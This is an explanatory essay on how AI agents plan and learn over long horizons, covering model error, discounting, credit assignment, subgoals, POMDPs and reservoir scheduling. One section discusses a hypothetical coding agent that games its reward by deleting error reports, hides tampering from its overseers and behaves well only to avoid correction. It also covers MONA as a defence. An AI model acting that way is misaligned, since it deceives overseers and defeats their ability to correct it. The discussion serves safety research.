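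Planning makes the problem worse. A planner searches for the actions its model rates highest, and some actions get a high rating only because the model is wrong about them. The harder the planner searches, the more of these it finds. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem. One remedy is to train many models and distrust any predicted future on which they disagree. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) used 100 models for its long rollouts, while an earlier method used five.

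Taking longer steps is another remedy, because it gives the model fewer chances to go wrong.

| Length of step | Steps in ten years | Still on the path, with a 1% miss per step | Miss per step that would match the weekly model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 520 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Month | 120 | 30% | 4.3% |
| Year | 10 | 90% | 41% |

A year is harder to predict than a week, so a yearly model will be wrong more often per step. The last column shows how much more often it can be wrong before the advantage disappears. For example, a yearly model that is wrong 20% of the time still beats a weekly model that is wrong 1% of the time.

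Coarser variables help for a similar reason. A model that predicts each customer's orders will be wrong about most customers, but many of those errors cancel in the total, and the firm only needs to know whether the total is high or low. However, coarse variables can hide fatal problems. A yearly model may show a healthy profit for a firm that runs out of cash in July. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes hierarchical models that work at several time scales at once, with a coarse level that covers long periods in few steps and a finer level that handles the near future.

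### When a shorter horizon gives a better plan

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that even with unlimited computing, looking further ahead can lead to worse plans when the agent has to learn its model from limited data. Suppose two plans differ by 2 million in first-year profit and would actually earn the same in year 10, but the model's year-10 estimate for each could be off by 20 million. If the agent includes the year-10 estimates in its comparison, their errors can outweigh the 2 million difference and lead it to choose the less profitable plan.

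The argument uses two discount factors. The first, γ_eval, is part of the problem and is used to measure the agent's actual performance. The agent plans with the second, γ. The two should match if the agent's model is perfect, but an agent with an estimated model often performs better, as measured by γ_eval, when it plans with a smaller γ.

They explain this as a case of *overfitting*, in which a method with too many options fits chance patterns in its data. When γ is zero, the agent takes the action with the largest immediate reward, and barring ties only one policy (a rule that gives an action for every situation) can look best. As γ rises, more policies can look best, depending on what the model predicts. In a world with ten situations and two actions, there are 1,024 possible policies, and with γ close to one at least 256 of them could look best. With so many candidates and so little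 data, one will probably look good by luck.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the value the agent loses is no more than

(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) × *R* + 2*R* / (1 − γ)² × √(ln(2*SA*Π/δ) / 2*n*)

Here *R* is the largest possible reward, *S* and *A* are the numbers of situations and actions, Π is the number of policies that could look best, and *n* is how many times the agent has seen each action in each situation. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which shrinks as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from planning with a flawed model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The best γ is usually between the extremes and rises as the agent collects more data.

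Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated worlds of that size, with γ_eval at 0.99, or about 100 steps ahead. With data from 5 to 50 short runs, the best planning factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, or about two or three steps ahead, and it rose with more data.

A firm may need to plan more than two or three years ahead. In those random worlds, today's action probably has little effect on where the agent is twenty steps later, so the agent loses little by ignoring the distant future. But a factory's rewards nearly all come late, so an agent that counted only the first two years would never build one. The theorem covers this case too, since the first part of the bound becomes large.

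Recent experiments also support a middle range, at least for physical control. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best horizon was 6 to 14 steps on all four tasks, and at 20 steps performance on three of them fell by between 8.8% and 85.8% relative to the standard setting. Each step lasts a fraction of a second, and the planner, unlike a firm pouring concrete, sees the real world again after each one. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports that accuracy one step ahead is a poor way to choose a model for long plans. On the task it studied, that test would have selected the worst planner of three, though three models are too few to show why.

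An agent can use different horizons for different predictions. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) varied the horizon with how accurate the model was around each situation, which made learning more efficient. A firm could do something similar by counting its loan repayments for all ten years, because the contract fixes them, and giving less weight to detailed demand figures after year 3. It would still need a rough estimate of later demand, and some uncertainty about that demand will remain however good the model is.

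### How patient language models are

A language model that writes scenarios may also have to choose between them, so it matters how the model weighs sooner rewards against later ones. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gave models a standard questionnaire about smaller sums now and larger sums later. The models discounted later sums less steeply than people do, with a hyperbolic discount rate *k* below 0.005 per day, against about 0.013 for people. At these rates, 100 paid in a year is worth at least 35 today to such a model and about 17 to a typical person.

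In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) found that two earlier models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were less patient than people, and that GPT-3.5 simply chose whichever reward came sooner. The seven models in *Artificial Finance* (2025) clustered at the patient end of a ranking of 53 countries. Some gave answers implying that a reward becomes more valuable the longer it takes to arrive.

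It may be wrong to say that a model has a discount rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the amounts and delays and found that most models' choices fitted no sensible discounting pattern. For the one model with a clear pattern, turning on step-by-step reasoning changed the rate. Rios-Sialer and colleagues likewise found that reasoning made a smaller model more impatient and a larger one more patient.

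Most of these questions concern delays of weeks or months, but Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked about years. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. In some versions, the money was useful only if it arrived within a deadline of one to five years, which only the $20,000 could meet. The small open model they studied most closely chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time, and the smaller Claude models among them relied on a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

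Even that test gives every amount and date, so it is much easier than planning a plant. But it suggests that designers shouldn't leave discounting to the language model. The model can describe the futures, and ordinary software can apply a fixed discount factor to the results. This works for a few large decisions that someone sets out as a calculation. An agent that runs a company also makes hundreds of small choices about prices, hiring and maintenance. Unless they all go through the same software, the weight the agent gives to later years will depend on how its developers trained it.

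## Training an agent to act on distant outcomes

Developers usually train an agent to pursue results through *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent acts and receives rewards, and a training algorithm makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. If the algorithm multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor of 0.99 for each day of delay, a reward five years away keeps 0.99^1,825 of its value, or about one hundred-millionth. A billion dollars in five years then counts for about as much as eleven dollars today. For the reward to keep half its value, the daily factor must be about 0.9996. For an agent that acts once an hour, the hourly factor must be about 0.99998.

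Choosing a higher number is easy, but the agent still has to work out which of its actions produced the reward. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem. By the time the plant in the earlier example pays off, an agent running the firm will have made thousands of decisions, of which perhaps a dozen mattered.

*Self-Credit* (2026) describes the usual setup for training language-model agents, in which the agent takes a series of turns and the whole attempt earns a single reward of one or zero at the end. GRPO, a popular algorithm, has the agent try the same task several times, then makes every action in the better attempts more likely and every action in the worse ones less likely. This also reinforces mistakes made in successful attempts. Mistakes are more common in failed attempts, so the agent should eventually unlearn them, but that may take a great many attempts.

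### How the cost grows with the number of steps

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) isolates one reason that learning from distant rewards takes more data. At each step, an agent saw a handwritten digit and got an immediate reward for naming it correctly. Its answers had no effect on later rewards, but the researchers made the algorithm credit each answer with the rewards that followed it, over a window that they varied from 1 to 256 steps. The amount of training data the agent needed to reach 99% accuracy grew roughly linearly with the length of the window, because each extra step added another irrelevant reward that had to be averaged out.

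Training is harder when the only feedback is a single yes-or-no result at the end. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a simple hypothetical task in which one of two actions is slightly better at every step, and the chance of final success depends on the average quality of all the steps. With ten times as many steps, each action has a tenth of the effect on the result, and detecting that effect takes about a hundred times as many attempts.

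If the computation needed for training grows linearly or quadratically with the number of steps, a developer with enough computing power can still manage it. Barak and Edelman argue that it may grow much faster. They consider an agent that gets a reward only after *H* steps. If each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching any reward shrinks exponentially as *H* grows.

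| Chance of a dead end at each step | Reaches the end of 10 steps | Reaches the end of 100 steps | Reaches the end of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | effectively 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The arithmetic is right, but the chance of a dead end depends on the agent as well as the task. An agent that hits a dead end in 1% of steps finishes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. If other training first lowers that rate to 0.1%, the agent finishes more than once in three attempts. The exponential drop in success is therefore a severe problem for an agent that starts out acting at random, but may be a mild one for an agent that is already fairly competent.

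Dead ends also vary a great deal between kinds of work. A programming agent can undo almost any edit, so a bad step usually wastes only time. A firm can go bankrupt, but its risk depends more on how much time passes than on how many decisions it makes. A firm with a 5% chance of failing each year has about a 60% chance of surviving ten years, whether it makes ten decisions in that time or ten thousand.

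The other premise, that feedback comes only at the end, doesn't hold for a firm, which gets orders, bills and complaints every week. An agent can also learn from the firm's failures if the reward reflects their size, since a loss of 5 million is better than a loss of 40 million. With a yes-or-no reward, GRPO can't learn from a set of attempts that all fail, because they all get the same reward.

Even when feedback comes only at the end, the number of attempts an agent needs doesn't have to grow exponentially with the number of steps. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that explores systematically and proves that it needs at most about *C* × *H*³ / ε² attempts to get within ε of the best possible result, where *H* is the number of steps, leaving aside how complicated the agent's estimates are. Doubling the number of steps therefore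 raises the limit eightfold if *C* stays the same. *C* measures how hard it is for one body of experience to cover every situation the agent might get into. It stays small in a maze whose corridors keep rejoining, but if every choice leads somewhere new and the paths never meet again, it can double with each step, which makes the limit exponential. The algorithm also requires calculations that are impractical for large problems.

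The same work shows that even short tasks can be hard to learn. In one two-step problem, an agent that sees only the total reward needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of features the reward depends on. The number of attempts grows only with the square of the number of features if the agent sees the reward for each step.

Barak and Edelman's argument about the real world is stronger. They point out that chess programs learned so well partly because a program can return to any position and try a different move. Nobody running a firm can go back to an earlier year and try a different decision.

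### Estimating what a half-finished plan is worth

An agent can learn something each day, without waiting ten years for the result, by using *value estimates*, which predict the total reward still to come from a given situation. For example, a firm with a half-built plant has earned nothing from it but is closer to a profit than a firm with an empty field, so its estimate should be higher. In the most common method, the algorithm adjusts the estimate for today's situation towards today's reward plus the discounted estimate for tomorrow's situation.

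This works only if tomorrow's estimate is roughly right, and early in training it isn't. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters with a simulated combination lock. The lock is a chain of situations, each with two possible actions. One moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agents learned from data that covered the whole chain evenly, so none had to find the way by luck. One agent updated its estimates one step at a time, while another looked 64 steps ahead before relying on an estimate.

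As the chain grew from 256 to 4,096 situations, the one-step agent got worse faster than the other agent. Its estimates fitted their neighbours about as well as the other agent's did, but they were much further from the true values. The error was largest far from the goal, because each estimate included the error of the next one plus a small error of its own. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

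Language-model agents often don't use value estimates because, as *GraphHCA* (2026) notes, training a second network to produce them takes a lot of computation and is difficult when rewards are rare. *GraphHCA* instead bases an action's credit on the chance of success after it divided by the chance before it. If signing a contract raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, the ratio is 1.5. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step, and gives step credit more weight where the model's confidence in its response was lower. It reports a higher average success rate than the methods it was compared with on simulated household chores and online shopping.

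Those tasks take dozens of steps at most. An agent can also repeat them until it can estimate well the chance of success from each situation, whereas a firm passes through each situation only once.

### Rewarding progress along the way

Another remedy is to reward the agent for progress before the final result. In 2022, OpenAI trained an agent to craft a diamond pickaxe in the game Minecraft, which takes a skilled player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. The developers split the task into a series of much shorter ones by rewarding the agent for each item that a player must collect on the way. They could do this because they already knew the required steps.

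Rewarding each step can work very well. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes an experiment by Lightman and colleagues on mathematics problems. A model trained on judgements of each step of a solution was significantly better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on the final answers. But the training took 800,000 human judgements, and Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that no developer of agents could afford that for every task. Much of the later research tries to generate the judgements automatically, but they warn that automatic judges tend to reward steps that merely look plausible.

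Misjudging a step is particularly harmful in long-term planning because the right step often looks bad at the time. If a developer rewards the agent for each quarter's cash balance, the agent will learn never to build a plant. A better reward would be the change in the firm's long-run value, but someone has to estimate that value, and the agent will learn to pursue the estimate, including its errors.

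### Setting subgoals to shorten the horizon

An agent can also split a long task into stages. One part of the agent chooses the next subgoal, and another works out how to reach it. If each subgoal takes 50 steps, a 2,000-step task requires only 40 subgoal choices, so errors have fewer places to build up.

Park and colleagues tested this on four difficult simulated robot tasks, such as rearranging eight cubes and guiding a humanoid through a giant maze. Their agents learned from up to a billion steps of recorded behavior per task, about a thousand times the usual amount. Four standard methods failed completely on the eight cubes, even with all the data, and often stopped improving well short of success on the other tasks. Making the networks 35 times larger did not fix this. The researchers' own method, SHARSA, sets subgoals and also looks many steps ahead before relying on a value estimate.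 It was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master all of them.

SHARSA assumes that the recorded behavior is already close to the best available over short stretches, so the agent mainly has to learn how to combine those stretches. Firms' recorded behavior from month to month may not be that good. SHARSA also has only two levels, and a ten-year plan might need more.

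Shortening the horizon can also throw away information the agent needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) constructs small problems in which an agent that learns only from short segments can't find the best plan, however much data it has. One resembles the choice facing a firm that can save 1 million a year by skipping maintenance, until the machinery fails in year 10 at a cost of 20 million. In every three-year segment before the failure, skipping maintenance looks better. The proofs concern invented problems and apply to agents that ignore everything outside the segment. SHARSA attaches a value estimate to the end of each segment, which could in principle reflect the worn machinery if the agent's description of the situation includes it.

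### Practising in a simulator

A simulator gives an agent the same advantage that chess programs have, since it can fail with little consequence and return to any point. It also lets developers train the agent backwards. They start it one step from the goal, where it will soon succeed by chance, and then move the starting point back one step at a time. On a combination lock with *H* steps and two options at each, random guessing from the start succeeds on average once in 2^*H* tries, while working backwards takes only a few tries per step. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) lists robotics and game-playing projects that have trained agents this way since 2017.

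Even with a simulator, agents learn slowly. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* trained agents on a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2 for between 13.6 and 82.6 billion steps. The paper roughly estimates that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to match the largest possible model after 5 billion steps, making the person 100 to 1,000 times as efficient. It also notes that the agents started from nothing, while people bring a lifetime of experience to the game.

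An agent can practise Dota 2 in the game itself, but a simulated economy only approximates the real one. An agent trained in that simulation will exploit its errors, just as a planner exploits those of a flawed world model. Simulators therefore help most with the parts of a long plan whose rules people know well, such as construction schedules and loan repayments.

### Learning from short tasks and human text

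The easiest remedy may be to avoid training on long tasks. Barak and Edelman expect developers to train powerful systems mainly on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word in a text. They estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, while a future model might train on a trillion. They equate that to 5 million years of reading, but their own figures give 500,000.

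The text used to train language models describes many long-term consequences. A model trained on thousands of company histories can learn that factories take years to earn back their cost, without having to wait years to observe it. But relying on this text to train an agent assumes that a model that can describe a long-term strategy will also carry it out.

OpenAI's Minecraft agent shows how much prior learning can help. Before any reinforcement learning, it learned to imitate people from about 70,000 hours of online video. A second agent trained with the same rewards but without the videos achieved almost nothing. Imitation let the first agent succeed often enough to learn from the rewards, which corresponds to moving to a lower row in the earlier table.

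The growth of METR's task time horizon also suggests that skills carry over from shorter tasks to longer ones, but it can't show how much, because developers don't generally publish how long their training tasks are. Better software for managing memory, running tools and recovering from errors also lets the same model complete longer tasks, according to *The Horizon Gap*. The survey describes the central training problem as spreading one reward over dozens of actions, and acknowledges that it under-represents unpublished work in industry. So there is good evidence that training on short tasks helps with somewhat longer ones, but very little on whether it helps with work whose results take years to appear.

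This has changed how an older forecast looks. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. Her estimate depended on the *effective horizon length*, which is roughly how much experience a system needs before it can tell whether a change to its behavior was an improvement. Late rewards lengthen the horizon, and so do rare or noisy ones. The data required grows in proportion to the horizon, so a system that needs a year to tell would require about 32 million times as much data as one that needs a second. Cotra considered both short and long horizons, and the choice between them greatly changed the result.

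The experiment with handwritten digits partly supported her assumption. The amount of data needed grew linearly with the horizon, but this growth was added to a fixed amount that the agent needed to learn the digits. The total is therefore roughly proportional to the horizon only when the growing part is much larger than the fixed part, and the researchers were unsure whether this happens in realistic tasks. They also found that a Dota 2 model needed about 2,000 times as much training as a digit model of the same size to use computing power efficiently. A longer horizon may explain some of that gap.

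Since then, developers have mostly taken the cheaper route of training systems on a huge amount of next-word prediction, then using reinforcement learning on tasks far shorter than a year. Cotra's proportionality may still hold for anyone who trains a system directly on year-long outcomes, but it is little help in predicting how well a system trained on shorter tasks will plan. There is no reliable general formula to replace it. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law holds for every environment. It found that an agent's average score did not extrapolate to larger training runs, although a rating similar to those of chess players did.

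### Long-term aims that nobody intended

Agents trained on short tasks seem likely to have short-term aims. Barak and Edelman give the example of an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests, and that later also writes the tests. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score now and collect easy rewards from then on. They think it wouldn't, because training scored each task separately and never rewarded it for doing worse on one task to do better on later ones.

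In the LessWrong discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, one commenter described how training could produce long-term aims unintentionally. Suppose a company rewards its AI programmer for how well its code does in the first hour after release, because this works better than having people review the code on paper. The reward favours good code, but it also favours code that hides its faults, for example by deleting error reports. Months later the company discovers the deletions, labels them as misconduct and trains the model against them. The model may learn to leave the reports alone, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that the company will never discover. The second would require it to take account of outcomes months away, although the company intended it to consider only the first hour.

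The commenter compared this to selecting among a mixed group of models. Suppose 95% of them care only about the short term and tamper whenever they would gain from it, while 5% have long-term aims and behave well for now to avoid correction. If late penalties eliminate 90% of the tamperers and none of the others, the models with long-term aims rise from 5% of the group to about 34%. If the penalties eliminate 99% of the tamperers, they rise to about 84%. Nobody knows the real proportions, and the 5% could be zero. But the example shows that better detection of short-term cheating can make the problem worse if it misses models that are behaving well only for now.

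Edelman objected that this scenario requires companies to ignore this concern. Tampering would have to stay almost perfectly hidden, which is hard even for a very capable system. Some of it would be discovered and hurt the company's profits, giving the company good reason to deal with the cause.

This is a strong reply to the idea that tampering would go unnoticed, but in the commenter's story the company does notice, and the danger comes from how it fixes the problem. The commenter answered that a company can quickly train away any problem common enough to cost it money, and that this training selects for better-hidden misconduct. Afterward, an honest model and a patient, dishonest one look the same from the outside. The disagreement is therefore about whether companies would pay for a slower investigation once the visible problem was gone. One way to investigate is to give a trained model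 opportunities to cheat when it has every reason to think nobody will ever find out.

Another approach is to remove the agent's incentive to set up later rewards for itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed a training method called MONA, in which later events don't affect the reward for an action. The reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in the long run, so the agent acts on the overseer's view of the future. Across three test settings, including one where an agent could tamper with a sensor, MONA prevented multi-step cheating that ordinary reinforcement learning produced, even when the overseer could not detect it. But an agent can still try to win approval dishonestly within a single step, as David Lindner, one of the researchers, explained on the podcast AXRP (2025).

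MONA limits an agent's long-term planning to moves the overseer can recognise as good. An overseer who understands why a firm might build a small plant now and expand it later can teach an agent to do that, but one who compares only the fixed plans will reward it for building the large one.

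## Writing a plan that branches on later information

The plan to build a small plant and expand it later fit in a short table because the firm was waiting for only one piece of news. A plan that spans years usually has to allow for many pieces of news, some of them unreliable. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s how to describe such problems and solve them exactly, but the exact solution is practical only for small problems. Most research since then has looked for ways to find good plans without solving the problem exactly.

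### States, signals and beliefs

The standard description is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) defines it by the possible states of the world, the actions, the observations, the probability that an action turns one state into another, the probability of each observation in each state, the reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor. The agent also starts with a belief about which state it is in. "Markov" means that the state includes everything about the past that still affects the future. For example, if a rival's next move depends on last year's price, the state must include that price.

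Suppose a hydroelectric company thinks in autumn that there is a 30% chance of a dry year. A dry year costs it 40 million in shortages unless it has bought backup power, which costs 10 million in autumn and 14 million in February. Just before the February deadline, the company measures the mountain snow. The reading is low in 80% of dry years and 20% of wet ones. The hidden state is whether the year is dry or wet, the actions are buying and waiting, and the observation is the snow reading.

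The agent updates its belief with Bayes' rule. After it takes action *a* and sees observation *o*, the new probability of state *s*′ is

*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) / *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*)

Here *T* is the chance that the action leads from state *s* to state *s*′, *O* is the chance of the observation in *s*′, and the sum covers every state *s* the agent might have been in. Dividing by *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*), the overall chance of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

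The company's actions don't affect the weather, so the sum equals its earlier belief. The overall chance of a low reading is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. A low reading raises the probability of a dry year from 30% to 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%, and a high reading lowers it to about 10%. The company can then keep only the new probability, because it contains all the information from the past about the state.

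### Deciding only on what the agent knows

A *policy tree* is a contingent plan for a POMDP, written out in full. The company's best tree is to wait in autumn, buy in February if the reading is low, and otherwise not buy.

Each action in the tree may depend only on what the agent knows when it acts, a rule called *non-anticipativity*. If two futures look the same up to some date, the agent must take the same actions in both up to that date.

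Software can easily break the rule by accident. Suppose a program simulates a thousand possible years, works out the best autumn decision for each, and averages the costs. It buys backup only in the dry years, so the average cost is 3 million. No company could achieve that average, because in autumn it can't tell which of the thousand years it will get.

A less obvious mistake is to assume that the agent will know everything from the next step onwards. A program that assumed this would put the average cost of waiting at 4.2 million, because it would count the 14 million cost only in the 30% of years that turn out dry. If the company has no snow survey, waiting costs 12 million on average, so the program would turn down backup power at 10 million and lose money on average. It would also assign no value to a survey, because it assumes the agent will get the same information for free.

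### Working backwards

The exact method is *backward induction*, which starts with the last decision and works back to the first. In February, after a low reading, going without backup has an expected cost of 63% of 40 million, or about 25 million, so the company should buy backup for 14 million. After a high reading, the expected cost of going without is about 4 million, so it shouldn't buy. In autumn, the expected cost of waiting is therefore 38% of 14 million plus 62% of about 4 million, or 7.7 million. Buying at once costs 10 million, so the company should wait.

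In general, the value of a belief is

*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of [ *R*(*b*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*) *V*(*b*′) ]

where *R*(*b*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and the sum covers every observation that might follow. The best action comes from inside the sum at every later step, so the planner credits the agent with reacting sensibly to news it hasn't received yet.

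| Plan | Expected cost (millions) |
|---|---|
| Buy in autumn | 10 |
| Never buy | 12 |
| Buy in February whatever the reading | 14 |
| Buy in February only if the reading is low | 7.7 |

The *value of information* is how much better the best plan does when the agent will learn a fact before it has to decide. The company's best plan costs 10 million without the survey and 7.7 million with it, so the survey is worth 2.3 million. A perfect forecast in February would cut the cost to 4.2 million, so it would be worth 5.8 million, and no survey can be worth more than that. A planner can calculate this upper limit for each of many unknowns and ignore the unknowns where it is low.

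Information has no value to a planner if it doesn't change the plan, even if it changes the planner's beliefs. Suppose a cruder survey gives a low reading in 60% of dry years and 50% of wet ones. The probability of a dry year would be 34% after a low reading and 26% otherwise. Neither is high enough to justify paying 14 million in February, so the company should ignore the survey and buy in autumn. A good survey is also worthless if acting on it is too expensive. If backup power cost 30 million in February, the company wouldn't buy it then even after a low reading, and the best plan would again be to buy in autumn.

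If nobody else reacts to what an agent learns, free information can't make its best plan worse, because the agent can always ignore it. But a supplier who knows that the company has just seen a low reading may raise the price.

### How fast the tree grows

With two possible observations between decisions, the number of decision points doubles at every date. A plan with four decision dates has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 points. A plan with quarterly decisions over ten years has 40 dates and 2^40 − 1 points, or about 1.1 trillion. Backward induction also has to examine the points that other actions would have led to. With two possible actions at each date, the total is about 4 × 10^23 points.

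A planner can shrink the tree by deciding less often or by grouping observations. Replacing quarterly decisions with four well-chosen dates removes nearly all the decision points, but the agent can then respond to new information only on those dates.

The planner can also merge branches that lead to the same situation. Suppose each quarter's sales are either good or bad, and only the number of good quarters so far affects the future. A firm that has had three good quarters out of ten then faces the same decision whichever three they were. Merging such branches reduces the 1.1 trillion points to 820. Much of the skill in practical planning is finding a short summary of the past that allows this merging.

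### How hard the worst cases are

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compares how hard it is, in the worst case, to find the best policy when an agent sees all, none or part of the state. When the agent sees the full state, the time needed grows moderately with the size of the problem. When it sees nothing, the problem is NP-complete, which means that every known method takes exponential time on the hardest cases. When it sees part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder still. In this last case, even after unlimited computing in advance, the agent most likely couldn't store the best policy in a form that it could consult quickly as events unfolded.

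These results assume a list of every state. Planners usually describe a problem by its facts instead, and twenty yes-or-no facts are enough to describe a million states. Rintanen showed in 2004 that with such a description, finding a contingent plan that is sure to reach its goal can take time that grows as the exponential of an exponential. In 1999 Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that for problems with no deadline, no algorithm can always determine whether there is a plan that beats a given target. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes that this holds for all the main ways of scoring a plan. For a ten-year plan with fixed decision dates, an algorithm can in principle determine this, because the number of possible plans is finite, though enormous.

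Accepting a simpler plan makes planning a little easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best policy among those with a short description is in a lower complexity class than finding the best policy of any size, though it is still very hard.

Worst-case results concern the hardest possible problems, so they don't show that ordinary problems are equally hard. The hydroelectric company's problem, for example, is a POMDP that a person can solve in a few minutes. The results also don't rule out finding a plan that is good but not the best, although Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk showed in 2001 that guaranteeing a plan close to the best can also be infeasible in the worst case. The results apply equally to human planners, who still manage to run dams and companies. They do show that nobody should expect one fast method to solve every such problem. Practical methods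 either give approximate answers or rely on some special feature of the problem.

### Sampling possible worlds

*Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced POMCP, an approximate method. POMCP needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward. The agent never writes out the whole tree or its probabilities.

The agent represents its belief by a collection of sampled states, called *particles*. If 30% of its particles are dry years, it gives a dry year a probability of 30%. To choose an action, it repeats the following steps as many times as it can:

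1. It picks a particle at random and assumes for the moment that this is the real world.
2. It moves down the tree, choosing actions as it goes and letting the simulator produce the observations. It prefers actions that have done well in earlier simulations, plus a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
3. When it reaches a history that isn't in the tree, it adds one new point there and finishes the simulation with a simple rule, such as choosing actions at random.
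4. It adds the total reward to the running average of every action it took on the way down.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. It then receives a real observation and keeps only the part of the tree that matches it. The particles for its new belief come from simulations that produced the same observation.

The choice between actions in step 2 uses the quantity

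*V*(*ha*) + *c* √(log *N*(*h*) / *N*(*ha*))

where *V*(*ha*) is the average result of action *a* after history *h*, *N* counts visits, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. The bonus makes the search return occasionally to actions that had a bad start, while most of the effort goes to promising ones.

POMCP obeys non-anticipativity because its tree branches on what the agent has seen rather than on the true state. A simulated dry year and a simulated wet year with the same snow reading reach the same point in the tree and share one set of averages, so the agent can't choose differently in the two. Silver and Veness proved that if the belief is correct, the averages converge on the true values as the number of simulations grows.

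POMCP was tested on games far too large for exact methods. In a version of Battleship with about 10^18 possible states, it sank all the ships more than 25 moves sooner on average than a simple strategy that many people use. Most of that gain came from simulating outcomes, and the search tree added little. The tree mattered more in a version of Pac-Man with about 10^56 states, where the player can sense only nearby walls, food and ghosts. There, POMCP scored about 260 without expert hints, compared with 130 for simulations with no tree. Each decision took seconds at most.

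The method would be less reliable for a ten-year plan. Suppose the agent runs 100,000 simulations, and each quarter brings one of two equally likely observations. Even if it always took the same actions, it would visit each possible history only about 100 times by the middle of year 3, and less than once by early in year 5. Beyond that, its estimates would come mainly from the simple rule. If the rule is random, the estimates leave out the benefit of reacting to news. For example, if the rule chose at random whether to buy backup power in February, the estimated cost of waiting would be 13 million, and an agent relying on that estimate would wrongly buy in autumn. Silver and Veness got better results when they built some knowledge of the game into the rule.

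Rare events are another weakness. With 1,000 particles, there is a 90% chance that none represents a state with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If that state would bankrupt the firm, the search will usually miss that risk. Adding particles for disasters helps, but someone has to know which disasters to add.

### Scheduling reservoirs over years

Brazil gets most of its electricity from hydropower, and some of its reservoirs can store water from one year to the next. Water used this month saves fuel, but it won't be there if next year is dry. Planners therefore have to compare a known saving today with uncertain costs years ahead. They do this with *stochastic dual dynamic programming*, which Pereira and Pinto published in 1991 and demonstrated on a system of 39 reservoirs.

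The tree would be too large to write out. With 20 possible rainfall outcomes a month, five years of monthly decisions have about 10^78 possible histories. A table of reservoir levels would also be too large, because 39 reservoirs with only ten possible levels each have 10^39 combinations.

Pereira and Pinto's method instead estimates, for each month, a curve that gives the expected cost of all later months for any amount of stored water. The curve slopes downwards because more water now means burning less fuel later, and it flattens out because each extra unit of water saves less than the one before. A curve of this shape lies on or above every straight line that just touches it, so a planner can approximate it from below with a set of such lines.

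The program finds the lines by going back and forth through the years. In the forward pass, it simulates several sequences of rainfall, makes each month's decision using the lines it has so far, and records the reservoir levels it reaches. In the backward pass, it starts from the last month and solves each month's problem again at those levels for a range of possible rainfall. For each level, it calculates the average cost from then on and how much one more unit of water would have saved. The cost and the saving define a new line, which it adds to the previous month's set.

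Suppose that at a level of 50 units the expected later cost is 200 million, and one more unit would save 3 million. The new line then puts the cost at 170 million for a level of 60 and 230 million for a level of 40. The true costs may be higher but can't be lower, at least under the rainfall model the program uses. As the program adds lines, they give a rising lower limit on the cost of the best plan. The forward simulations estimate the cost of the current plan. When the two figures are close, the planner knows the plan is nearly as good as any plan could be. Few other methods offer this guarantee for decisions years ahead.

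The result is a contingent plan without a written tree. Each month, the operator measures the reservoirs, looks up the lines, and releases the amount that minimises current cost plus estimated later cost. Brazil's official model plans five years ahead in monthly steps and simulates some years beyond that, because a model that ignored everything after year five would drain the reservoirs as that year ended.

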